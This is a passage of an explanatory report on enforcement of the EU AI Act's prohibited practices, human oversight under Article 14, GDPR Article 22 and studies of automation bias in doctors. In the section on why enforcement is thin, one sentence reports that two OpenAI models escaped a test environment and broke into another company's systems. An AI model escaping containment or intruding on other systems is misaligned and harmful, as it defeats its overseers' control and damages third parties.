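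Denmark, by contrast, provided for enforcement of the bans first. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains that the Danish law on the AI Act covers only the enforcement of Article 5, and that Denmark will add the rest as more of the Act takes effect. When the duties to label chatbots and deepfakes began in August 2026, Denmark already had authorities for the bans, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that it had not yet named a supervisor for the new duties and that citizens had no national route for complaints.

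Complaints matter because the people affected by a banned practice are often the first to notice it. Under Article 85 of the Act, anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account. EU data protection law goes further by letting people take a data protection authority to court if it ignores their complaint.

### What did Denmark inspect?

In September 2026, the Danish agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited practices in several sectors, including telemarketing.

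A company that sells by telephone could use AI to find people in debt and press them to buy, which might break the ban on exploitation. It could also use AI to read emotions from people's voices, which is legal with customers but not with employees. An inspector would therefore need to check how the company has set up the software, as well as which product it bought.

The 2024 draft of the law published by the Danish parliament (Folketinget) gives inspectors fairly strong powers. They can carry out technical examinations, bring in independent experts and call on the police for help.

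The headline and summary of the agency's announcement mention no violation or fine. This is weak evidence that the companies were complying. The draft law lets an authority publish its decisions on prohibited practices but does not require it to, so Denmark could order a company to change its software without the public hearing about it.

### Italy's warning about a stress detector

The clearest published decision citing Article 5 comes from an authority applying a different law. Myndoor, a small company near Milan, sells a plug-in for the workplace chat services Slack and Teams. Employees who switch it on let an AI model estimate their stress from their messages. Employers pay for the plug-in and could ask for a weekly report on the average stress level if at least ten employees were using it.

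The Italian data protection authority, Garante Privacy, inspected Myndoor in June 2025 after reading press reports about the company. In its *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026), the authority accepted that only one employer had ever received a report, and that this employer could not tell which employees it described. The authority closed the case without establishing a violation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian Data Protection Authority closed investigation into Myndoor*. But it issued a formal warning because another employer might be able to work out who was stressed. For example, if ten people in a company of eleven use the plug-in, an average reveals a good deal about each of them.

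PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* (2026) calls the decision one of the first in Europe to invoke both data protection law and the AI Act against a workplace AI product. The warning rests on data protection law and on Italian rules that forbid employers from collecting information irrelevant to the job. The authority cited the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition only as a further reason why employers must not receive such information.

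That citation is questionable because Myndoor analyses text, and the Commission interprets the ban as covering only biometric data. The Italian authority does not mention this difficulty in its discussion of the ban, but Article 5(1)(f) contains no such limit, which supports the authority's reading. A court may eventually have to choose between the two readings. The choice will affect many products, because software that analyses messages is much easier to introduce in an office than cameras that analyse faces.

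The warning was useful even without the AI Act. By December 2025, five months before the decision, Myndoor had told the authority that it had changed its system so that it no longer received users' identities.

### Hungary's law on facial recognition at protests

On 18 March 2025, the Hungarian parliament passed a law that in effect banned Pride marches and made attending one an infraction, a minor offence punishable by a fine. Parliament adopted the law within 24 hours and without public consultation. The same package let the police use facial recognition for every kind of infraction, including jaywalking. It took effect on 15 April 2025, ten weeks after the AI Act's ban on live facial recognition by police did.

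In *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, Simon, Iwańska and colleagues (2025) describe the system as they understand it. The police film a demonstration and take still images from the footage. A state forensic institute's software converts each face into a biometric template and compares it with a register built from identity cards, passports and driving licences. It returns codes for the five closest matches, and a police officer decides which match, if any, is the person in the picture. The new law lets the police connect to this system directly.

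Simon and colleagues, who work for four civil liberties groups, argue that this breaks Article 5(1)(h) for three reasons:

- **It is live.** A direct connection lets police identify protesters within moments, while they are still at the march.
- **It is law enforcement.** Hungary calls the offence an infraction, but it punishes people for it. The Court of Justice looks at the nature of an offence and the severity of the penalty as well as at its name.
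- **No exception applies.** Identifying people at a banned march fits none of the three purposes for which the Act allows live identification.

The second reason is strong and the third is hard to dispute, but the first depends on facts that outsiders do not have. The groups inferred from the legislation that officers can search the register during a demonstration. They filed a freedom of information request to confirm this and asked the AI Office to get the technical details from Hungary. If the police searched the footage only the next day, the ban would not apply, and the Act's separate rules on recorded footage do not start until December 2027.

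The groups' second argument, which does not depend on timing, is that the law also violates the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects privacy and peaceful assembly. They cite *Glukhin v. Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using facial recognition to find and arrest a peaceful protester.

Budapest Pride went ahead on 28 June 2025 despite a police ban, and more than 100,000 people attended by most estimates. The police announced in July that they would not fine the participants, so no court had to examine the use of facial recognition in their cases.

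The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had publicly asked Hungary to let the march take place, and the Commission said it was examining the law. Six months after the law was passed, the Commission had not opened infringement proceedings, the procedure by which it can take a member state to the Court of Justice. ECNL, a non-profit that works on civil society law, renewed the demand in *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025) on 30 September 2025, after police had banned another Pride march, this one in the city of Pécs. ECNL and two other groups also asked for interim measures, which would suspend the law until the Court ruled. The Court does not appear to have ruled on whether the Hungarian law breaches Article 5.

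The case shows a gap in enforcement. A national authority is poorly placed to stop its own country's police from doing what parliament has just allowed. The Commission can sue the country, but it does not have to, and such cases usually take years. A protester who is fined can rely on Article 5 in a national court, and the judge can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret the article. This may be quicker, but someone has to break the national law first.

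### What happened to Clearview AI's fines?

Data protection law has a longer enforcement record against practices like those in Article 5, and Clearview AI is the best-known case. The American company has collected billions of photographs from websites and social media and sells a facial search engine, mainly to police. European authorities began fining it years before the AI Act banned such scraping.

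| Country | Fine | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million | March 2022 |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million | May 2022 |
| Greece | €20 million | July 2022 |
| France | €20 million | October 2022 |
| France | €5.2 million, for not showing that it had obeyed the first decision | May 2023 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million | September 2024 |

EU countries have fined Clearview a total of almost €96 million, and as of late 2025 they appeared to have collected none of it. Clearview argues that EU law does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. European authorities can seize assets in Europe, but American courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines. A tribunal cancelled the British fine in 2023, but a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back.

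Some authorities and campaigners have therefore turned their attention to the people who run Clearview. The Dutch authority announced in 2024 that it was investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. The privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria in October 2025. The risk of arrest on a trip to Europe gives managers a stronger reason to comply than fines the company can ignore.

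The AI Act's higher fines, such as €35 million, would not help an authority that cannot collect €20 million. Pursuing Clearview's customers in its own jurisdiction is more useful. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview without a legal basis. That fine relied on an older law that covers searches of a scraped database, which Article 5 of the AI Act does not.

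Fines work better against companies with operations in Europe. France fined Amazon €32 million for the way it monitored warehouse workers, and the country's highest administrative court reduced this to €15 million in December 2025, as PPC Land notes. Amazon could contest the amount but not ignore the decision, because it has warehouses and bank accounts in France. The AI Act will probably work the same way, putting real pressure on employers, banks and large technology companies but little on anonymous nudifier sites.

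### Why is the record so thin?

Nearly two years of bans without a known fine could mean that the bans are working. Companies have had warning since 2021, when the Commission proposed the first bans, and few large companies would risk 7% of their turnover for a feature that infers employees' emotions from their faces. There may also have been few offenders to begin with, because several of the bans are narrow and data protection law already restricted some of the same practices.

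It could also mean that hardly anyone is looking for violations. A year after the bans began, most countries were missing from the Commission's list of contact points. The AI Office also has other urgent work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office gained powers over the most advanced models, days after OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. In October 2026, Computerworld's *Her er de alvorlige AI-incidents* (2026) described two serious incidents as possibly the first big test of the AI Act. The Commission had earlier refused to tell the magazine which incidents had led it to call an extraordinary meeting on AI safety, so some enforcement may be happening without being made public.

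Time explains only part of the lack of reported enforcement. Authorities could not impose the Act's fines until August 2025, and the Italian case took eleven months from inspection to decision. However, France's data protection authority fined Google €50 million in January 2019, eight months after the EU's general data protection law took effect. That authority had existed for four decades, whereas many countries were still setting up theirs for the AI Act.

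Deterrence also depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a company would earn €2 million from a banned practice and expects a fine of €35 million if an authority finds out. The company would profit on average unless the chance of a fine is above 2/35, or about 6%. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million that earns €200,000 from the practice would profit even if a fine were certain, because the fine cannot exceed €140,000. Many companies obey the law without making this calculation, and others fear bad publicity. But fines can do little to deter the rest in a country where no one can impose them.

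The lack of supervision is therefore the better explanation for the lack of fines in most countries so far, but this does not mean that violations are common. Large companies may well have dropped doubtful products on their lawyers' advice, while small and foreign ones carried on. The popular nudifier sites still online when the new ban began are consistent with this, although it was too early to test the ban.

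Inspections of randomly chosen companies would help most to settle the question. If an authority checks 30 call centres at random and finds no violations, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 10% of call centres break the rules. After 300 clean inspections, that figure falls to about 1%. The Danish results would be much more informative if the agency published how many companies it inspected and how it chose them. Inspections that follow complaints or press reports, as in Italy, can uncover violations but cannot show how common they are.

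Researchers could also compare the workplace software that suppliers offered before and after February 2025. If suppliers removed emotion recognition from the European versions but kept it in the American ones, that would be good evidence that the ban had changed their behaviour. Archived product pages and user manuals would be enough for a first study.

Some of the figures needed to judge enforcement should already exist. Article 74(2) requires market surveillance authorities to report to the Commission every year on the prohibited practices they found and the measures they took, and Article 99(11) requires member states to report their fines. The Act does not require the Commission to publish these reports. The Commission must publish annual figures on live facial recognition by police, and it could do the same for the other bans without a change in the law.

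## What does the law require of human overseers, and why?

The AI Act allows a high-risk system only if, among other things, a capable person can oversee it. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) connects this requirement with three aims: catching the system's errors and biases, keeping someone answerable for the result, and giving the people affected individual treatment. Other writers add protecting human autonomy, but Article 14 does not mention it. The article's stated purpose for oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

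### Catching errors and bias

Under Article 14, the overseer is a last safeguard, mainly against risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of software that analyses airline passenger records to find possible criminals. The software produces only probabilities, so police officers review its results before deciding whether to investigate a passenger.

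A second check helps only if the overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. An overseer who corrects half of those errors but wrongly overturns 5% of the 900 correct outputs removes 50 errors and adds 45. Reviewing all 1,000 cases then reduces the number of errors by only five, from 100 to 95.

Corrêa and colleagues list three common obstacles to human oversight: overseers may rely too much on the system, have too little time, or know too little to challenge it. They conclude that regulators still seem to prefer having human oversight as an extra safeguard. That preference is reasonable only if overseers remove more errors than they add, and experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt that they do.

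### Keeping someone answerable

Software has no legal personality, so it cannot compensate a victim, and the threat of punishment does not deter it. If a doctor reviews an AI system's diagnosis before treatment, a patient harmed by a mistake has somebody to hold responsible.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that a human overseer can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to take over.

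In a more mixed case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Investigators criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive, but prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver probably could have prevented the crash by watching the road, and so had some control over the outcome. But Uber had created a job that required watching a car drive itself for hours, which people do badly.

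The law can also hold someone responsible without requiring a human overseer. Courts can order companies and public authorities to pay compensation, and the AI Act's fines fall on providers and deployers. Adding a human may even make it harder to hold these organisations responsible. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, did not cover systems in which a human played a role. Companies therefore had a reason to claim that a human was involved without explaining what that person did. The paper also quotes the scholar Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies allow public agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

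Elish's objection still allows overseers to be held responsible, but it limits what they can fairly be blamed for. An overseer who ignored a mistake despite having the information, time and authority to correct it deserves some of the blame. If the employer withheld any of these, most of the blame belongs to the employer.

### Treating people as individuals

To illustrate the case for empathy, Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher whose pupil keeps failing exams. The teacher talks to the pupil, learns about an undiagnosed illness or younger siblings who need care, and offers more time or another kind of test. Software that applies the same standard to everyone would only record another failure.

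Many officials do not work like that teacher. An official who has to decide 60 applications in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, including writing the decision. Software can at least process every page of every file. Attention also varies between officials. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum decisions, found that one Miami judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%.

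A person still has an advantage when an important fact is missing from the file or the rule fits the case badly. But an official can use that advantage only with enough time to ask questions and permission to make exceptions. The argument therefore supports a right to talk to someone who can change the decision, but gives little support to requiring an official to sign every result. EU data protection law gives affected people such a right in some cases, but the AI Act does not.

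### What providers must build in

Under Article 14, the provider must make effective oversight possible by building measures into the system, specifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, a provider could add a button that pauses the system and tell deployers how many cases one overseer can reasonably handle.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official page with the current wording, sets out five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". In the case of software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, they could mean the following:

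- **Understand the system.** The dispatcher knows that the software is less accurate for callers with strong accents, and can notice when it starts to malfunction.
- **Remain aware of automation bias.** The dispatcher knows how tempting it is to accept the ranking without listening to the call.
- **Interpret the output.** The dispatcher knows whether "priority 2" describes how ill the patient is or how certain the software is.
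- **Overrule the output.** The dispatcher can send an ambulance to a caller whom the software ranked last, or decide not to use the software at all.
- **Stop the system.** The dispatcher can switch it off without losing the calls that are waiting, because the system must come to a halt "in a safe state".

According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the duty on automation bias is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias, and the Act names no other. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a mere notification requirement and add a warning to the manual. They argue that a warning is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

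Their reading fits the article as a whole, since a dispatcher who has read the warning and still accepts every ranking is not exercising oversight. But the text only requires that overseers be "enabled" to remain aware of automation bias, and a provider could reasonably object that it does not control how customers run their offices. Tiredness, workload and lack of training all contribute to the bias, and are mostly the deployer's responsibility.

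Laux and Ruschemeier also explain that the duty will be hard to enforce because one bad decision rarely proves automation bias. The overseer may have made an independent mistake. They suggest that experts could examine working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. Records showing that someone approved 200 files in 20 minutes, or one every six seconds, would reveal inadequate review without a psychologist's assessment.

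Laux and Ruschemeier note that a provider worried about automation bias may design a system that encourages people to overrule it too often. The deployer and the people affected would then bear the consequences of the resulting errors.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

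The word "separately" matters because a second check catches more errors if it is independent of the first. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one in ten false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in 100. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the rate stays at one in ten. In practice the rate would probably be somewhere in between, because a blurred photograph of a lookalike can fool both people for the same reason. Recital 73 of the Act limits the burden by allowing one of the checkers to be the person operating the system.

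EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. A shop that searches for known thieves may therefore need two employees to confirm a match, while the police in the same country may need only one officer. A false match in these exempt areas can lead to arrest or deportation. Police sometimes have to act quickly, which justifies an exception for emergencies, but an asylum office usually has time for a second person to check the match.

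### What deployers must do

Article 26(2) requires deployers to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. Authority is the easiest of these to neglect. An overseer lacks real authority if they need a manager's permission for each correction or lose a bonus for slowing down the work. The Act does not define "support", but it should include enough time.

Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. A provider or deployer that breaks the oversight rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

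Corrêa and colleagues think the Act only partly supports the aims of oversight. They criticise how it divides duties between providers and deployers, and its lack of rules on how an organisation should arrange oversight and how long oversight must last. Some of this flexibility is useful, since a hospital and a bank need different arrangements. But Articles 14 and 26 set no minimum time per case and no share of errors that overseers must catch, so most of the practical meaning of "effectively" will have to come from tests and technical standards.

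### Approving and monitoring

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of human involvement that people often group together as "human in the loop". In the first, the system cannot complete a decision until a person contributes, for example by approving a loan. In the second, often called "human on the loop", the system decides by default, and a person monitors it and can intervene.

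They test the difference by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the loan officer goes home, no loans go out, but an automatic loan system keeps issuing loans after the person monitoring it goes home. A system that waits for approval and one that gives someone 30 seconds to object may look almost the same on a screen, but only the second goes ahead when the person is distracted.

Monitoring can take place at different times:

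- **During operation.** A person watches the system and can prevent or change a decision before it takes effect.
- **Afterwards.** A person reviews a week's decisions and adjusts the system. This improves later decisions, but it comes too late to change those already made.
- **In advance.** A person sets limits on what the system may do. Nobody can intervene in a car's emergency braking as it happens, but someone can decide beforehand how sensitive it should be.

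Baum and Laux argue that human oversight under Article 14 is a form of monitoring. They rightly add that approving every decision is not oversight if the person just clicks a button. However, Article 14 also uses approval, since its two-person rule forbids acting on a face match until both people have confirmed it. The Act therefore seems to let the choice between monitoring and approval depend on the circumstances. Approval suits rare decisions that are hard to undo, such as detaining someone, while monitoring suits decisions that are too frequent or too fast to approve individually.

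One person can do both jobs, but this creates a conflict. A recruiter who has used a ranking tool for years may start to rank candidates the way the tool does and stop noticing its mistakes. Baum and Laux suggest that someone more independent should also look for patterns across many decisions.

### Decisions without a human under data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. An organisation may make such decisions in only three situations:

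- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests;
- the person has explicitly consented.

If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. These rights support the aim of individual treatment better than the AI Act does, although the human may intervene only after the decision.

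Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might add a person just to avoid the restriction. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accept human involvement only if it is more than a "token gesture" and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, which excludes an employee who must approve whatever appears on the screen.

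### The SCHUFA ruling

In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a different way around Article 22, in which one organisation calculates a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells these scores to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan because of information from SCHUFA, the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its general method but kept the details secret. It argued that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

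The court rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores.

The Court of Justice wanted to close a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could keep its methods secret because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not explain methods it did not know. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so people are protected even if they never objected to automated decisions.

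The ruling set no percentage for "draws strongly". If a bank refuses 990 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, that suggests strong reliance but does not prove it, because careful loan officers who study each applicant's income and debts might independently reach the same result if the score is accurate. A better test would be to have the officers assess some applications before they see the score. If they would have lent to 200 of these applicants before seeing the score but refuse nearly all of them afterwards, the score effectively determines the decision.

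### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a separate part of its Digital Omnibus package. The amendment would allow a company to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Supporters see this as a useful clarification, because a human could in theory make almost any decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

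The proposal has not become law. Both the Council of member states and the European Parliament have to agree to it. The Council discussed a compromise text in February 2026 that, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Parliament should have its own position in February 2027, after which the two sides will negotiate. Until a change takes effect, the current Article 22 and the *SCHUFA* ruling apply.

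### Why adding a human does not make a system low-risk

Genuine human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it doesn't affect whether a system falls under one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that depends on the system's intended purpose. A tool for assessing asylum claims therefore falls under a listed use even if an official makes the final decision.

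A high-risk system stays high-risk under the Act even when a human overseer has real power to change its results. The Act requires oversight because the system is high-risk, so if having an overseer made it low-risk, a company could remove the duty by complying with it. If even a powerless overseer were enough to change the classification, a company could hire someone just to click "confirm" and escape all the high-risk requirements. The claimant would then face the same software with fewer protections.

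Human involvement can still help a provider qualify for the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk. For example, if software only corrects the grammar of an assessment that an official has already finished, the official's role may help to show how little the software does. But the European Commission warns that providers cannot obtain the exemption just by adding a requirement for human involvement. It also tells providers to assess connected components together, so they cannot split a high-risk system into several supposedly harmless ones.

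These guidelines are a draft and will not be binding, but they follow the Act closely on this point, since Annex III lists intended uses and has no exception for systems with a human reviewer.

### One hiring tool under all these rules

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for 20 administrative posts at a hospital. The hospital buys software that a small firm has built on another company's language model. The software works much like the recruitment systems that Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) describe in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. It extracts the relevant facts from each CV, converts them and the job description into lists of numbers, measures how well the two match, and ranks the applicants. The top 140 go to a recruiter, and the other 260 are automatically rejected.

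The software is high-risk because Annex III covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The recruiter's involvement does not change this. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) advises employers that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a human has the final say. The exemption does not apply because it excludes profiling, which includes scoring people on their suitability for a job. The software would be a prohibited practice only if it also inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews.

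As the provider, the small firm must design the software so that people can oversee it, even though the firm did not make the language model. Punzi and colleagues warn that such firms may struggle to get the technical information they need from the model's developer. If the firm does not know why the model's output favours certain CVs, it can hardly explain this to the recruiter.

As the deployer, the hospital must choose a recruiter who understands the jobs, train them to use the software, and let them depart from the ranking. It must also give them enough time to read the applications. At five minutes each, the top 140 take about 12 hours and all 400 take about 33.

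The recruiter should also look for bias. Suppose the software forwards 40% of the 200 men (80) and 30% of the 200 women (60). The women's rate is 75% of the men's. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss the same two rates in an example where the provider has promised that no group's rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. If the software treated men and women alike, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time, so the recruiter has good reason to investigate. The gap does not prove discrimination, because the men may have had more relevant experience. Staying above 80% would not prove fairness either, because EU discrimination law does not rely on the provider's threshold. The recruiter will not notice the gap by reading only the forwarded applications, so the software must also show figures for the people it rejected.

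Article 22 of the GDPR is the hospital's most immediate problem. Nobody looked at the 260 rejected applications, and the GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a decision the article covers. The hospital would struggle to show that automatic rejection was necessary for entering into employment contracts, because a recruiter could have read every application in a working week. Its argument would be much stronger with 40,000 applications, which would take more than 3,000 hours to read. The data protection authorities accept that automated sifting may be necessary when an employer receives an exceptionally high number of applications. Consent is a poor alternative because applicants who want the job can hardly refuse.

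The hospital could also give the recruiter a role in the rejections. The legal effect of this depends on what the recruiter can do and what they actually do.

| The recruiter's role in rejections | Is the system high-risk? | Is this enough oversight under the AI Act? | Does Article 22 of the GDPR apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must approve each rejection and cannot change it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can change the result, but has 20 seconds per application and follows the score | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
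| Monitors automatic rejections and can reverse them | Yes | Possibly, with enough time and information | Yes, for rejections that nobody reviewed |
| Reads each application and makes an independent decision | Yes | Probably | No |

The answer for the recruiter with 20 seconds depends partly on *SCHUFA*. That case concerned a credit agency, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to job applications. A court seems likely to do so if recruiters almost always follow the score, because a rejected applicant faces the same difficulty as the person refused a loan.

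Having the recruiter monitor automatic rejections may satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The rejections may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, which concerns each individual decision. The hospital therefore cannot assume that complying with one law means complying with the other.

The simplest solution is for the recruiter to read every application and use the ranking only to decide which to read first. The extra 21 hours of work is modest for filling 20 posts. The hospital should not wait for the AI Act's high-risk duties to begin in December 2027, because Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

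## Do human overseers catch AI errors?

Human overseers catch some AI errors, but in most experiments they miss many others and overturn some correct outputs. Whether they reduce the total number of errors depends largely on how often the system is wrong.

### How good does an overseer have to be?

Suppose a system is wrong in a share *p* of cases. An overseer reverses a share *c* of the wrong outputs, which removes errors, and a share *f* of the right outputs, which adds errors. Oversight reduces the total only if

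*pc* > (1 − *p*)*f*, which means *c*/*f* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

In other words, the overseer must be more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one.

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. The overseer reverses 40% of the 50 wrong outputs and 5% of the 950 right ones. That removes 20 errors and adds 47.5, so the total rises from 50 to 77.5. At this error rate, an overseer reduces total errors only if they are more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one, and this overseer is eight times as likely.

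| Share of outputs that are wrong | Break-even ratio | Right outputs an overseer can afford to reverse if they catch 40% of the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

As an AI system gets better, it becomes harder for a person to improve on it. An overseer who is useful today could start to do harm after the system is upgraded, even if they work just as carefully.

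The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. If a doctor reviews only the scans that software has classed as healthy, she may find a tumour when she correctly reverses a result, while a mistaken reversal usually leads to an unnecessary test. If each error removed is ten times as harmful as each error added, the break-even ratio in the example falls from 19 to 1.9, and the overseer does more good than harm.

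The formula also compares the overseer with the system working alone, which is only one way to define success. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding goals for human oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting and correcting its individual errors, and working with it so that the two outperform either alone. A more modest test is whether people do at least as well with the system as without it. This is the relevant test where the alternative to AI is an unaided person, as in much of medicine.

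### Experiments with doctors

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues report an experiment in which participants failed both the modest test and the demanding one. The researchers asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. They told participants that the system was 96% accurate, then made it deteriorate. It was right in 90% of the first ten cases, then in 60%, 50% and finally none.

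In the first ten cases, participants were right 81% of the time, which was worse than the AI would have done alone. In the last ten, when the AI was always wrong, they were right 58% of the time. That was much better than the AI alone, but they would have done better without its advice. Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Their unaided answers did not get worse during the experiment, but from the eleventh case onwards, this group was less accurate after seeing the AI's advice than before.

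Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly, 18 said they had noticed changes. Participants also lost confidence in their own judgement faster than they lost trust in the AI.

A real system would rarely go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and a doctor would normally also have the patient in the room. In the last ten cases, the researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture on the screen, which may itself have confused people. But a collapse this extreme should have been easier to notice than the slow decline of a real product.

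*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with a more reliable system. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 exam-style questions, first alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer with links to its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

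The physicians clearly did better with the AI than without it, but that does not show whether they caught its errors. The published counts imply that the AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer. They ended up with the right answer in 31 (34%) of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 (10%) of the 644 where it was right. The first rate is a little over three times the second, but at this AI error rate it would have to be seven times the second for the physicians to match the AI alone.

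The system ran on Llama-4 Scout, a fairly weak model by the standards of late 2026. With GPT-5, the strongest model Chanda and colleagues tested, the same system answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly, which would raise the break-even ratio to about 13.

The links to sources helped in some cases and did harm in others. Among physicians who had first chosen the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI, 23 of 25 kept their own answer when no source seemed to support the AI's, but only 8 of 23 did when a source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, but the pattern is worrying because a careful overseer would check the sources.

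Other trials have also found that doctors with AI do not clearly outperform the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several, including a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues. In that trial, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Neither approach was clearly better than the AI alone.

Training in AI use does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six pieces of advice. These doctors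 scored 73% on average and the others 85%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial is weaker evidence of automation bias than its title suggests. The comparison group received correct advice, so part of the gap between the groups may come from good advice helping one rather than bad advice misleading the other. To show that bad advice misleads doctors, researchers need to compare it with no advice.

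In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians and found that a systematically biased AI made them 11.3 percentage points less accurate than they were without AI. *From model failure to system harm* notes that image-based explanations of the AI's reasoning did not significantly protect them. The size of the effect can vary, however. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that cues about the AI's likely accuracy raised the scores of doctors facing planted errors by 7.6 points.

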